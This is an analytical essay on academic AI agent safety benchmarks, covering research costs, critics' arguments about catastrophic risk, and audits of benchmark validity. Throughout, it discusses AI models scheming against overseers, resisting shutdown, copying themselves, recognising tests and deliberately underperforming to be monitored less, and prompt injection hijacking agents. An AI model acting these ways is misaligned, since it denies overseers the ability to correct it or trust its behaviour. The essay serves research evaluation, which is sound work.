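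At least one funder explicitly asked for agent benchmarks. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of AI safety research, invited proposals for tests of how well language model agents perform consequential real-world tasks. The call came before nearly all the growth in agent safety benchmarks and may have encouraged it. However, the call was mainly about agents' capabilities, and Li and colleagues left pure capability tests out of their catalogue, so it can't directly account for most of the 40 benchmarks they list.

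Reviewers may also prefer harms that they can picture. A leaked salary list needs no explanation, while an agent that evades its developer's control needs a good deal. If reviewers have this preference, benchmarks of familiar harms should have passed peer review more often. Li and colleagues give the share for each kind of risk as of early 2026:

| Main risk tested | Benchmarks | Peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
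| Attacks on an agent's memory | 7 | 71% |
| Privacy | 6 | 67% |
| Prompt injection | 5 | 60% |
| Misuse of tools by the agent | 5 | 60% |
| Pursuing a goal in unintended ways | 4 | 50% |
| Harm to physical surroundings or the wider system | 3 | 33% |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 | 25% |
| Interaction between agents | 9 | 22% |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 | 17% |

The gap between the two ends of the table is weaker evidence for the idea than it looks, because 71% is five benchmarks out of seven and 17% is one out of six. If the kind of risk made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten.

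The bigger problem is that the autonomy benchmarks are newer. All six date from 2025 or 2026, and peer review takes months, so several may have been awaiting a decision when Li and colleagues counted. The memory group goes back to 2024 and had more time. A fair comparison would follow benchmarks from the same year until reviewers had accepted or rejected them, and would include papers never submitted. Some autonomy benchmarks also come from outside universities, where people have less need of a conference acceptance. For example, RepliBench, which tests whether an agent could copy itself to other computers, came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

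One row also contradicts the idea. An agent committing fraud at a user's request is about as easy to picture as any harm in the table, yet only one of the four benchmarks on harmful requests had passed peer review. The table therefore gives no good reason to think that reviewers steer researchers away from loss of control.

### When agent tests stop being cheap

The few hundred dollars in the calculation above buy several hundred short tasks with invented data. Tests of dangerous capabilities cost much more. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that the computing costs of benchmarks that accurately measure a model's security skills were becoming prohibitive. Outside testers often shared a single capped API connection and ran out of capacity before finishing a thorough evaluation. For some, the time to examine a model before its release had fallen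 from weeks to days.

Making a task realistic can cost more than the tokens used to run it. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. His team would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, on a market where governments also bid. At the lower price, one flaw costs as much as about 158 passes through AgentDojo with Claude Fable 5.2.

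These complaints come from specialists who test models before release, and only some of the complaints apply to universities. A group that waits for the public release has its own API account and no testing deadline, but its results arrive after the model is public. Rate limits can still be a problem, as they were for Debenedetti and colleagues with Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic sets higher limits for customers on higher usage tiers.

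Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies because companies grant early access voluntarily. A university group that buys ordinary API access after release depends less on a company's goodwill, which is another reason, besides cost, to favour small studies.

Agent research is cheap as long as it is small. This weakens the claim that academics choose agents in general because of cost. It strengthens the narrower claim that a group that had already chosen agents for other reasons would keep to short tasks in a closed environment to save money.

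### Following the products

Another obvious reason is that companies are selling agents. Li and colleagues attribute the spread of agent safety benchmarks to the rapid deployment of agents, but they don't test this claim. If they are right, academics are examining a technology as it reaches the public, as we would want them to.

The timing is consistent with deployment driving the growth in agent safety work. Academics were already short of GPUs in 2021, but the number of agent safety benchmarks grew most sharply in 2025, so the shortage alone can't explain the sudden growth. However, capable models that could use tools also became available through APIs, which made the experiments affordable at about the same time as agent products became important, so dates alone can't separate the effects of the two changes.

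Researchers' choices of what to test are more informative. Many of the benchmarks imitate products and services that people use or that companies want to sell, such as office assistants, web browsers, phone controls and banking. MCP-SafetyBench tests attacks through a particular protocol that connects agents to outside tools, and a researcher who only wanted a cheap experiment would have little reason to choose it. An earlier precedent is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying models of the BERT family more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. BERT drew academics because it was free, manageable and widely used.

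Deployment is also only a partial explanation. Researchers have built benchmarks for whether agents copy themselves to other computers or resist shutdown, although nobody sells agents to do either. They presumably did so because they were worried about loss of control. And if the aim were only to study agents as people use them, more of the tests would resemble real use. Only four of the 40 benchmarks run in containers, which are isolated environments with real software, and one uses live systems. Cost is part of the reason, and so is ethics, since a researcher can't attack strangers' mailboxes as an experiment.

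Deployment probably does more to determine the subject of a study, and cost does more to determine its size. This is an inference from circumstances, but a better test is possible. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. A researcher could compare what the successful safety applicants studied afterwards with what the unsuccessful applicants studied. If cost draws researchers to agents, the groups that received computing power should have moved towards other topics, whereas if deployment does, they should have stayed with agents and built bigger tests.

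## The argument that small-agent research says little about catastrophic risk

University groups keep their agent tests small partly to save money. Critics think that this removes the very things that would make the tests informative about catastrophe. In full, their argument has four premises:

1. Catastrophic risk comes from highly capable AI systems.
2. Small set-ups lack what makes such systems dangerous: long planning, awareness of being tested, concealment and wide authority.
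3. Findings made without those features do not transfer to systems that have them.
4. Skilled researchers are scarce, so work on small agents displaces work on catastrophic risk.

Together, the claims about capability, missing features and transfer imply that small-agent studies reveal little about catastrophic risk. They don't imply that the studies are harmful, since a study unrelated to catastrophe can still be useful, for example by helping to keep salary lists private. Critics who object to how academics spend their time also need the claim about displacement.

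The argument's premises come from writers who disagree about the remedy. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, criticises most AI safety research and wants people with a physicist's technical depth to work on the hardest problems. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recommends experiments on the largest models. A professor persuaded by both would conclude that email assistants were the wrong subject, but wouldn't know what to study instead.

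### Whether catastrophe needs a highly capable system

Anthropic compares supervising AI to judging chess moves. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. Similarly, people can supervise AI systems less competent than themselves, but a more competent system could pursue harmful goals without anyone noticing in time.

Recent outside assessments fit this picture. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than safeguards or safety gained through training. If they are right, more capable models will bring more risk unless the safeguards improve too. However, this was a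 light review by three METR researchers who worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed publication.

METR saw much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. It again judged the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

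In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether an AI catastrophe has to be a single decisive event. She describes an accumulative alternative that doesn't require any system to outwit its makers. Many smaller harms, such as security failures and the erosion of political and economic institutions, weaken a society until a shock makes it collapse.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such harms could build up. It argues that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network, and that groups of agents may collude or develop dangerous capabilities that no member has. Making each agent loyal to its own user doesn't prevent conflict, because users may want incompatible things.

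Small error rates compound when a request passes through many agents. An agent that mishandles one message in a hundred would look good on most benchmarks. But if a request passes through 100 such agents and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one mishandles it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the agents are copies of a single model, they might all fail on the same messages. Far fewer requests would then go wrong, but no agent would catch another's mistake.

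Harm may also depend more on how people use a model than on how capable it is. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email can be ordinary, because the harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. To make a model refuse to write any phishing email, developers would have to make it refuse to write emails at all.

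Narayanan and Kapoor limit this argument mainly to deliberate misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, which most small-agent studies test. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) accepts many of their points but rejects the blanket conclusion, since some safety measures do belong in the model. The argument also has little bearing on a model that evades its developer, because no human misuser is involved.

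These objections show that systems of modest ability could contribute to a catastrophe, but they do less to defend the typical small-agent study. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers test AI systems in isolation, and a study of one assistant in a sealed mailbox does the same. No one knows how to use an attack success rate to predict the decline of an institution. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to build strong attack tools around the best models, to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do, and a test with twenty invented messages is much weaker than that.

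So the premise is too strong if it means that only highly capable systems can cause catastrophes. The rest of the critics' argument still works if they claim only that the scenarios that would be hardest to reverse depend on such systems.

### What a small set-up leaves out

In *Core views*, Anthropic suggested that some problems might appear only once AI systems are smart enough to understand their place in the world, deceive people, or devise strategies that humans don't understand. If so, a test on a system without those abilities would miss these problems.

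But two of the four features in the premise, awareness of being tested and the ability to conceal, come mostly from the model. A study that puts a frontier model in a toy mailbox therefore includes both features to whatever degree the model has them. This makes the premise false of many small-agent studies, though it may hold for those that use small or old models.

Another problem for these studies is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. An assistant that leaves the salary list alone in an obviously fake office might not do so in a real one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has found models that recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and that it warns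 a model could deliberately underperform to get deployed or be monitored less closely.

This problem affects both companies' and universities' tests, but companies can draw on records of real use to make theirs more convincing. A student's simulated office, with twenty messages and stock names, is probably easier for a model to recognise as a test, so good behaviour there would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, but it could also be misleading if the model treats the scene as fiction and plays a villain.

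Whether an agent has wide authority depends on the experimental set-up, and no ethics board would let a student give an untested agent control of a hospital's real accounts. Researchers can give an agent fictional authority instead, as Anthropic did in its blackmail experiments. That is an adequate substitute only if the model treats the authority as real, so test awareness is a problem here too.

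Long planning requires both a capable model and a task long enough to need it. A frontier model that could work on a project for days won't do so if its task is to confirm a meeting. The critics are right that most existing tests are too short to require long planning, but researchers could lengthen the task without changing the model or giving the agent any real power.

### Findings that might carry over

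The argument against transfer is that scale changes models in kind. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large models differ qualitatively from small ones, and that the changes can be sudden and unpredictable. Its 2026 *Risk Report* still lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If the company that trains the models can't rule this out, academics testing the previous year's release can't either.

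How much this matters depends on the kind of finding. The 24% attack success rate in the email example could change with the next model release. The explanation for it may last longer, because greater capability alone doesn't separate instructions from data. Developers may train models to resist the known attacks, but researchers would still have reason to look for new ones.

Small studies are also better at showing that a defence is bad than that it is good. Suppose a student designs a monitor to catch an agent stealing files, and a weak agent gets past it. A stronger agent could presumably do the same, so the monitor is inadequate for both. But if the monitor catches the weak agent, we learn very little about whether it would catch a stronger one.

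Accidents can instead become rarer as models improve. A weak agent may delete the wrong folder because it misread a file name, and a better model might not make that mistake. A study that reports only a failure rate, without separating blunders from competent work towards a harmful goal, does not show whether the rate will rise or fall with better models.

Anthropic itself relies on some findings from less capable systems carrying over to more capable ones. In the *Risk Report*, it argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones, and it draws a similar, more cautious inference from experience with deliberately adversarial training. *Core views* also sets out a plan to train traits such as deception into models too small to be dangerous, so that researchers could study them in advance.

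Critics can reply that one Claude model resembles the next far more than a toy office resembles a real company. They can also say that a model trained to deceive may not behave like one that became deceptive unprompted. These are good reasons to doubt particular inferences, but they don't support a general rule that findings fail to transfer.

Anthropic's plan also suggests a better design for university studies. The company hoped to model how bad tendencies vary with scale so that it could anticipate sudden changes. That requires results from models of several sizes, because a study of a single model, however advanced, provides only one point on the curve. University researchers can get these results by buying API access to a range of models.

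The claim that safety research must use frontier models has also changed its meaning since 2023. Anthropic argued then that some safety methods could work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Anyone can now download models more capable than the large models of that time, so this is no longer much of a barrier. The argument that the most serious problems may arise only near human level is still strong, because it concerns the most advanced systems at any given date. The finding that only 2.7% of published safety contributions depended on a frontier model doesn't refute it, since nobody can publish experiments on systems that don't exist yet.

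In his notes on *Core views*, the researcher and designer Andy Matuschak criticises the essay for ignoring the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and staff. A company that builds frontier models has an obvious interest in the belief that safety requires them. That interest doesn't make the belief false, but it is a reason to look for independent support.

### Scarce researchers

Wentworth explains how displacement could happen without anyone choosing it. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting the information a model holds even when the usual evidence is unreliable. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and changes field. Bob works on debate and soon has some toy results. He thinks he is making progress, his funders agree, and he stays. If this happens across a field, most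 people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

A third character, Carol, glimpses the hard part of Alice's problem, sees no way to start, and turns to something easier within seconds. She justifies the switch afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version is still useful progress.

An agent benchmark would suit Bob because it reliably produces a table of results. Wentworth's story explains how a field could go wrong, but it gives no evidence that this has happened. He says he takes the field's poor state as given, and he acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones.

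His views on talent also weaken the claim of displacement. He thinks the hard problems require roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, which ordinary science and engineering students don't have. If so, a typical student who gave up email assistants to work on the hard problems would probably get nowhere, so little is lost if that student stays with email assistants. His complaint is stronger when applied to money and prestige, because funders and reviewers who get used to quick results may stop supporting the few people who could do the slower work.

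Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, goes further and argues that solving the wrong problem can do harm. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, so they are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, until someone has solved it. Solving it removes a reason to wait and leaves less time to solve the problems they don't see. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value" for human survival.

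Prompt injection is a good test of this argument because it is about as legible as a safety problem can be. Companies have sold agents for years without solving it, which counts against the assumption that leaders hold back when they can see a problem. One of Dai's commenters also challenged that assumption, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. If companies release agents anyway, a better defence against prompt injection protects people who are already exposed. It might still lead companies to give agents more authority sooner, so Dai's worry partly remains.

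Dai also discusses a reply drawn from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: researchers must sometimes start with obvious problems because more obscure ones may depend on solving them first. Anthropic says, for example, that its later work on having AI systems supervise one another would have been impossible without earlier work on training models from human feedback. Dai responds by asking whether there are still more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

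Others doubt that effort is as scarce as the critics suppose. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech argued that counting only self-described safety researchers misses most of the relevant work. The dedicated field was tiny compared with even one academic subfield, and ordinary research on making AI reliable overlaps with long-term safety. On this reasoning, 5,000 academics whose work was a tenth as useful for long-term safety would contribute as much as 500 dedicated researchers.

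The result depends almost entirely on the discount. If each academic counted as one-fiftieth of a dedicated researcher, the same academics would equal only 100 dedicated researchers. Critics of Leech's estimate thought that the core problems needed focused attention, which people with other aims would not give them. Leech used headcounts because they were easy to find, and agreed that a measure of value would be better. Numbers also don't help if everyone works on the same part of the problem. If safety requires both secure agents and a way to detect deception, extra people working on security can't make up for a shortage of people working on detecting deception.

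A more practical approach is for academics to do the research that companies neglect. Companies already have a commercial reason to stop their agents leaking files. They have less reason to find out how much damage a criminal could do with their products, because they might then have to admit to knowingly selling a dangerous tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead such tests. Hammond and colleagues identify another gap in research on the risks that arise between agents, which they consider badly understudied.

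Some of the work that companies leave undone is also closed to outsiders, so a professor's email study doesn't displace it. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use, which universities can't observe. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details could help others to speed up, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

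### A doctoral student with $5,000

Suppose a doctoral student has $5,000 of API credit and no access to the model's weights. That rules out interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a frontier model, as Anthropic notes in *Core views*. The obvious project is another prompt injection study. The credit would pay for 15 passes through AgentDojo with Claude Fable 5.2, at the earlier estimate of $317 a pass.

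The student could study long tasks instead. For example, an agent could run a fictional accounts department for 500 steps, reading an average of 100,000 tokens of instructions and past records at each step and writing 500. At Fable's full price, a run's 50 million input tokens and 250,000 output tokens cost $410, and the student can afford 12 runs. But most of the input repeats from one step to the next. If nearly all of it qualifies for Anthropic's discount on stored input, a run costs about $22 and the student can afford more than 200. The harder part would be building an accounts department that stays believable for 500 steps.

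Such a study could show that a bad behaviour exists, but it couldn't rule out a rare one. If the agent behaved well in all 200 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost about $660,000.

Test awareness is cheaper to study. The student could write two versions of each short task, one obviously artificial and one as realistic as possible, and see whether the agent behaves differently. AgentDojo-style cases cost about 50 cents each on Fable, so 2,000 of each version would cost about $2,000. If the cases were varied enough to count as independent, and the agent misbehaved in about a quarter of them, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points. Realistic messages are also longer and messier, which could itself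 change the agent's behaviour, so the student would need a further comparison to show that the model had recognised the test.

A cheap model might be enough for work on groups of agents. At the call length assumed earlier for AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about a tenth of a cent a call, so the credit buys more than 4.5 million calls. That is enough for 1,000 simulations in which 50 agents take 90 turns each. The student could vary how many of the agents share a model and see how often they all fail together.

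The credit would not help with theoretical work, which doesn't need it. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Dai, 2025) lists neglected problems such as the concentration of power after very advanced AI arrives, and whether AI systems will be competent enough at philosophy to help with safety research. A student could work on these with only library access, but might end up like Alice, with a better understanding of why the problem is hard but without a thesis.

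Small agents may also help with Dai's own goal. He thinks making an obscure problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. Demonstrating concealment or a hidden aim in a small agent might make the problem legible to policymakers faster than a theoretical paper would, because they can see what the agent did.

This student's small-agent research, then, mostly displaces other small-agent research. Yet another study using AgentDojo takes money and time that could go to studying long tasks, test awareness or groups of agents, which are all closer to the features that worry the critics. The argument is stronger against a senior theorist who takes up benchmarks because they are easier to publish, or a funder who supports only projects that promise a table of results.

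### Evidence that would bear on each premise

Whether catastrophe comes from highly capable systems depends partly on what counts as catastrophe. A definition that includes gradual institutional decline will cover more systems than one limited to a sudden loss of control. The rest is an empirical question, which investigators could help answer by recording whether serious incidents involve the newest models or large numbers of ordinary ones. Repeated outside reviews would also help. If METR kept finding low risk after models had become capable of great damage, and attributed this to safeguards, the link between capability and catastrophe would look weaker.

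Anyone can check the published code to see whether a small set-up lacks long tasks or broad permissions. Test awareness is harder to establish because a model may recognise a test without writing anything that reveals it. Researchers therefore need to compare its behaviour on artificial and realistic versions of the same task, as well as examine the text it writes.

The premise about transfer is the one that can be tested most directly. Before a new model comes out, researchers could take 50 findings from older or smaller models and publish a prediction for each, including whether the effect will grow, shrink or disappear. Testing the new model would show which kinds of finding had held. If predictions based on small-agent studies did no better than guesses by people who hadn't seen the studies, the critics would have a strong case.

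How much small-agent research displaces other safety work depends on what its researchers would otherwise have done. Funders could ask applicants to name their second-choice project, then track what people did after their agent proposals were rejected. If most moved to product work or left research, small-agent studies would be displacing little other safety work. If many moved to theory or to detecting deception, the critics would be right about the direction of the effect.

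Even then, someone would have to weigh a small chance of progress on a hard problem against a fairly reliable result on an easier one. That judgment depends on how likely each route to catastrophe is and how much time is left to prevent it. Experiments can inform those estimates, but people who agree on all the results may still reasonably disagree about the trade-off.

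## Audits of what agent safety benchmarks measure

A safety test set in a simulated office must measure the right thing there before we can ask whether its results hold in a real office. This is the problem of construct validity. Recent audits of agent benchmarks found that most don't check whether a safe agent is also useful, and most don't tell the agent which rules to follow. The audits' most striking claim is that different benchmarks rank the same models in unrelated orders, but this probably depends on a column of scores whose scale is reversed.

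### Forty benchmarks and their designs

Li and colleagues built their catalogue between January and March 2026. They searched four research databases for combinations of words such as "agent", "safety" and "benchmark", followed citations from three well-known benchmarks, and looked through the proceedings of five conferences. They kept five related resources out of the counts, including a set of recorded transcripts that tests whether a model can recognise danger. They then sorted the 40 benchmarks by six design choices:

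| Design choice | Most common | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Material the agent reads (13) | Other agents (9), pressure from the task or its incentives (8), the agent's own tendencies (6), the user (4) |
| Environment | Sandbox (34) | Containers (4), live systems (1), tools imitated by a language model (1) |
| Agent's powers | Fixed set of tools (26) | Open-ended tools (7), long plans with a memory (6), text only (1) |
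| Scoring | Fixed rules (28) | Language model as judge (7), a mixture (4), human rubrics (1) |
| What counts as failure | One forbidden action (16) | A pattern of behaviour (11), a harmful outcome (10), an underlying disposition (3) |
| Usefulness | Not measured (24) | Reported separately (12), combined with safety (3), needless refusals counted (1) |

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, the catalogue lists AgentDojo as containerised, although only a later set of terminal tasks needs a container. The first author also assigned a related set of labels recording the risks each benchmark covers, and three language models checked these for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the risk labels, but Li and colleagues say this figure probably overstates their reliability, because the models saw the existing answers. An independent second coder might move a few benchmarks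 between categories, but hardly enough to change the overall findings.

The six benchmarks that test an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving its overseers, relate most closely to the fear of losing control of AI. All six use a sandbox, and five don't measure usefulness. In one, the rate of scheming (covertly working against the people in charge) fell from 59% to 3% when the researchers removed a single tool, so the rate depends on the scenario at least as much as on the model.

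No benchmark in the catalogue has been checked against records of real incidents, so nobody knows whether agents with better scores cause less harm in use. Only two of the 40 give more weight to worse harms. In the others, sending an unnecessary notification could count the same as sending $10,000 to the wrong account. This is a serious gap for anyone studying catastrophic risk, because a model that fails half as often isn't safer if its remaining failures are far worse.

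Li and colleagues also argue that more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. They compare OpenAgentSafety, where agents using real software behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks, with ToolEmu's 23.9% failure rate. The comparison is unfair because the 23.9% belongs to the safest agent that ToolEmu's developers tested, and the two benchmarks use different tasks, models and definitions of failure. Isolating the effect of realism would require running the same tasks and models in both kinds of environment.

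### A perfect score for doing nothing

Suppose three email assistants each receive 50 messages containing the stranger's hidden instruction. One refuses every request, one is careful, and the third, from the original example, leaked the salary list 12 times.

| Assistant | Salary list stays private | Safety-only score | Does the job without leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 50 | 100% | 0 |
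| Careful | 49 | 98% | 44 |
| Original | 38 | 76% | 31 |

A benchmark that scores only safety would rank a useless assistant first. A developer could raise a careful assistant's score by making it refuse more, and an agent that kept crashing could get a perfect score. Twenty-four of the 40 benchmarks have this weakness.

The final column, the original example's strict measure of utility under attack, avoids it. ST-WebAgentBench uses a similar measure for 375 web tasks, each with policies the agent must respect, such as getting the user's consent. On average, agents completed tasks while following the policies less than two-thirds as often as they completed tasks overall.

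### Twelve models on four benchmarks

If agent benchmarks measured a single general safety quality, they should rank models similarly. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve models and four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how well an agent resists indirect prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target.

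They ran 50 cases per model on AgentHarm, 50 on InjecAgent and up to 250 on AgentDojo, and used ODCV-Bench's published scores. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

To calculate W, rank the models on each benchmark and add up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models get low totals and others high ones. If they disagree, the totals bunch together. Here is a case with three models, where 1 is the safest rank:

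| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The average total is 6, and the sum of the squared distances from it is S = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. For m benchmarks and n models, W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), which here is 24/216, or 0.11. If the third benchmark had agreed with the other two, the totals would have been 3, 6 and 9, giving S = 18 and W = 1.

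For the real benchmarks, Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94 across 11 models. The calculation excludes Llama 4 Maverick, which couldn't finish AgentHarm within its API limits. The p-value means that random rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the four rankings are essentially unrelated and that a model's apparent safety depends on which benchmark someone chooses.

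But random rankings on four benchmarks have an average W of 0.25, so 0.10 is below the average for chance. In the toy case, two of the three benchmarks agreed perfectly, but W was also very low because the third had the reverse order.

### The AgentDojo scores look inverted

The scores of five of the models show where the disagreement comes from. Higher numbers are supposed to mean less safe:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
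|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

On these numbers, every AgentDojo injection worked against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but no InjecAgent injection did. Grok 4.20 is the safest of the five models on AgentDojo and the least safe on the other three tests.

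A simple mistake would explain this. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus the "security" score from AgentDojo, the benchmark built by Debenedetti and colleagues. They appear to have run the version of AgentDojo made for Inspect, a testing framework. That version's documentation describes security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then, in brackets, as the targeted attack success rate, which is the opposite. If the software's security score is the share of attacks that succeeded, subtracting it from one gives the share that failed, and a reported attack success rate of 1.00 means the model resisted every attack.

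Published results for AgentDojo support this reading. In the Inspect version, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded 31.4% of the time against GPT-4o and 8.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both much older models.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) found that AgentDojo's fixed attacker tasks succeeded on the first attempt no more than 2.2% of the time against each of seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a different test, the same standard attack succeeded between 0.4% and 5% of the time against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

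Other results also suggest that the two models are hard to hijack. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models attacked other models over several turns, adjusting their approach as they went. The attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.5% against GPT-5.4. However, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that injections in a set of legal tasks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, so this model isn't always hard to hijack. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 9.5%, and neither rate is near 100%.

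A true 1.00 would also require the agent to complete all of the attacker's tasks, but even Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed only 83.3% of its ordinary tasks in the Inspect version when nobody was attacking it.

Li and colleagues noticed the three perfect scores and took them as real. They argue that very capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and point out that models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. But a scoring reversal would affect all four sets of tasks, so the similar rankings can't rule it out. The scores are very likely reversed, although only the scoring code or a sample of transcripts could prove it.

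Correcting the AgentDojo column would change the main result. The rounded scores in the published table give a W of about 0.15 without an adjustment for ties, close to the reported 0.10. Reversing the column raises W to about 0.45, which random rankings would reach only about 6% of the time. Grok 4.20 then ranks as the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rank near the safe end on each.

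That would still be modest evidence of agreement. Much of the agreement comes from Grok, without which W falls to about 0.26. InjecAgent then contributes nothing, because the other ten models all score zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results would also still diverge, with no successful injections on AgentDojo but the second-highest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench. The corrected data would therefore support neither the claim that the benchmarks measure a single quality of safety nor the claim that their rankings are unrelated.

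The correction matters most for construct validity. AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench measure different things, so their scores needn't agree. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are both supposed to measure resistance to prompt injection, so if the same model scored 1.00 on one and 0.00 on the other, at least one benchmark would be failing badly. Once the column is reversed, the strongest models get the same score on both.

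### What an attack success rate depends on

Even a correctly calculated success rate depends on the attack as well as the agent. In AgentDojo, the attacker usually wants something unrelated to the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* also tried injections that aimed for a wrong result close to the user's task. With these, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.8%, low enough to suggest that the problem was almost solved, to 13.7% on the first attempt and 32.4% within three attempts.

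Results for browser agents vary even more. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 without additional safeguards succeeded in Anthropic's own tests. The attacks and websites differed, so neither number measures the model's general vulnerability.

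An agent's measured vulnerability also depends on whether a benchmark counts attempts or behaviours. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which people tried to make agents carry out 37 kinds of harmful behaviour. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but attackers made it carry out 13 of the 37 behaviours at least once. The success rate is useful for estimating how often a casual attack will work, while the number of behaviours is more informative about a determined attacker who can keep trying.

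An average can also hide large differences between tasks. The overall rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in *Adaptive Adversaries* were too close to tell the models apart. But when the researchers repeated a test in which the model had to protect a secret, attacks succeeded in 30 of 60 trials against Opus, six against GPT-5.4 and three against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the attacker instead claimed false authority, attacks succeeded zero times against Opus, once against GPT-5.4 and 26 times against Gemini. Because the reversal appeared again in the repeat, it is better evidence than the W of 0.10 that the choice of test can change which model looks safest.

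### Rules that nobody stated

A benchmark that tests whether an agent follows rules should state those rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 agent benchmarks and found that only seven, or 9%, gave the agent rules specific enough to check. Another 61% gave no safety rules, and 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. The remaining five were unclear.

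The review began with 553 papers from one preprint database, and a language model removed those that didn't propose a benchmark. The model's decisions agreed closely with a human reader's on a sample of 100. The researchers then inspected the remaining 301 papers. Li and colleagues ended their search in the same month but found half as many benchmarks, so their catalogue of 40 is far from a complete count of the field.

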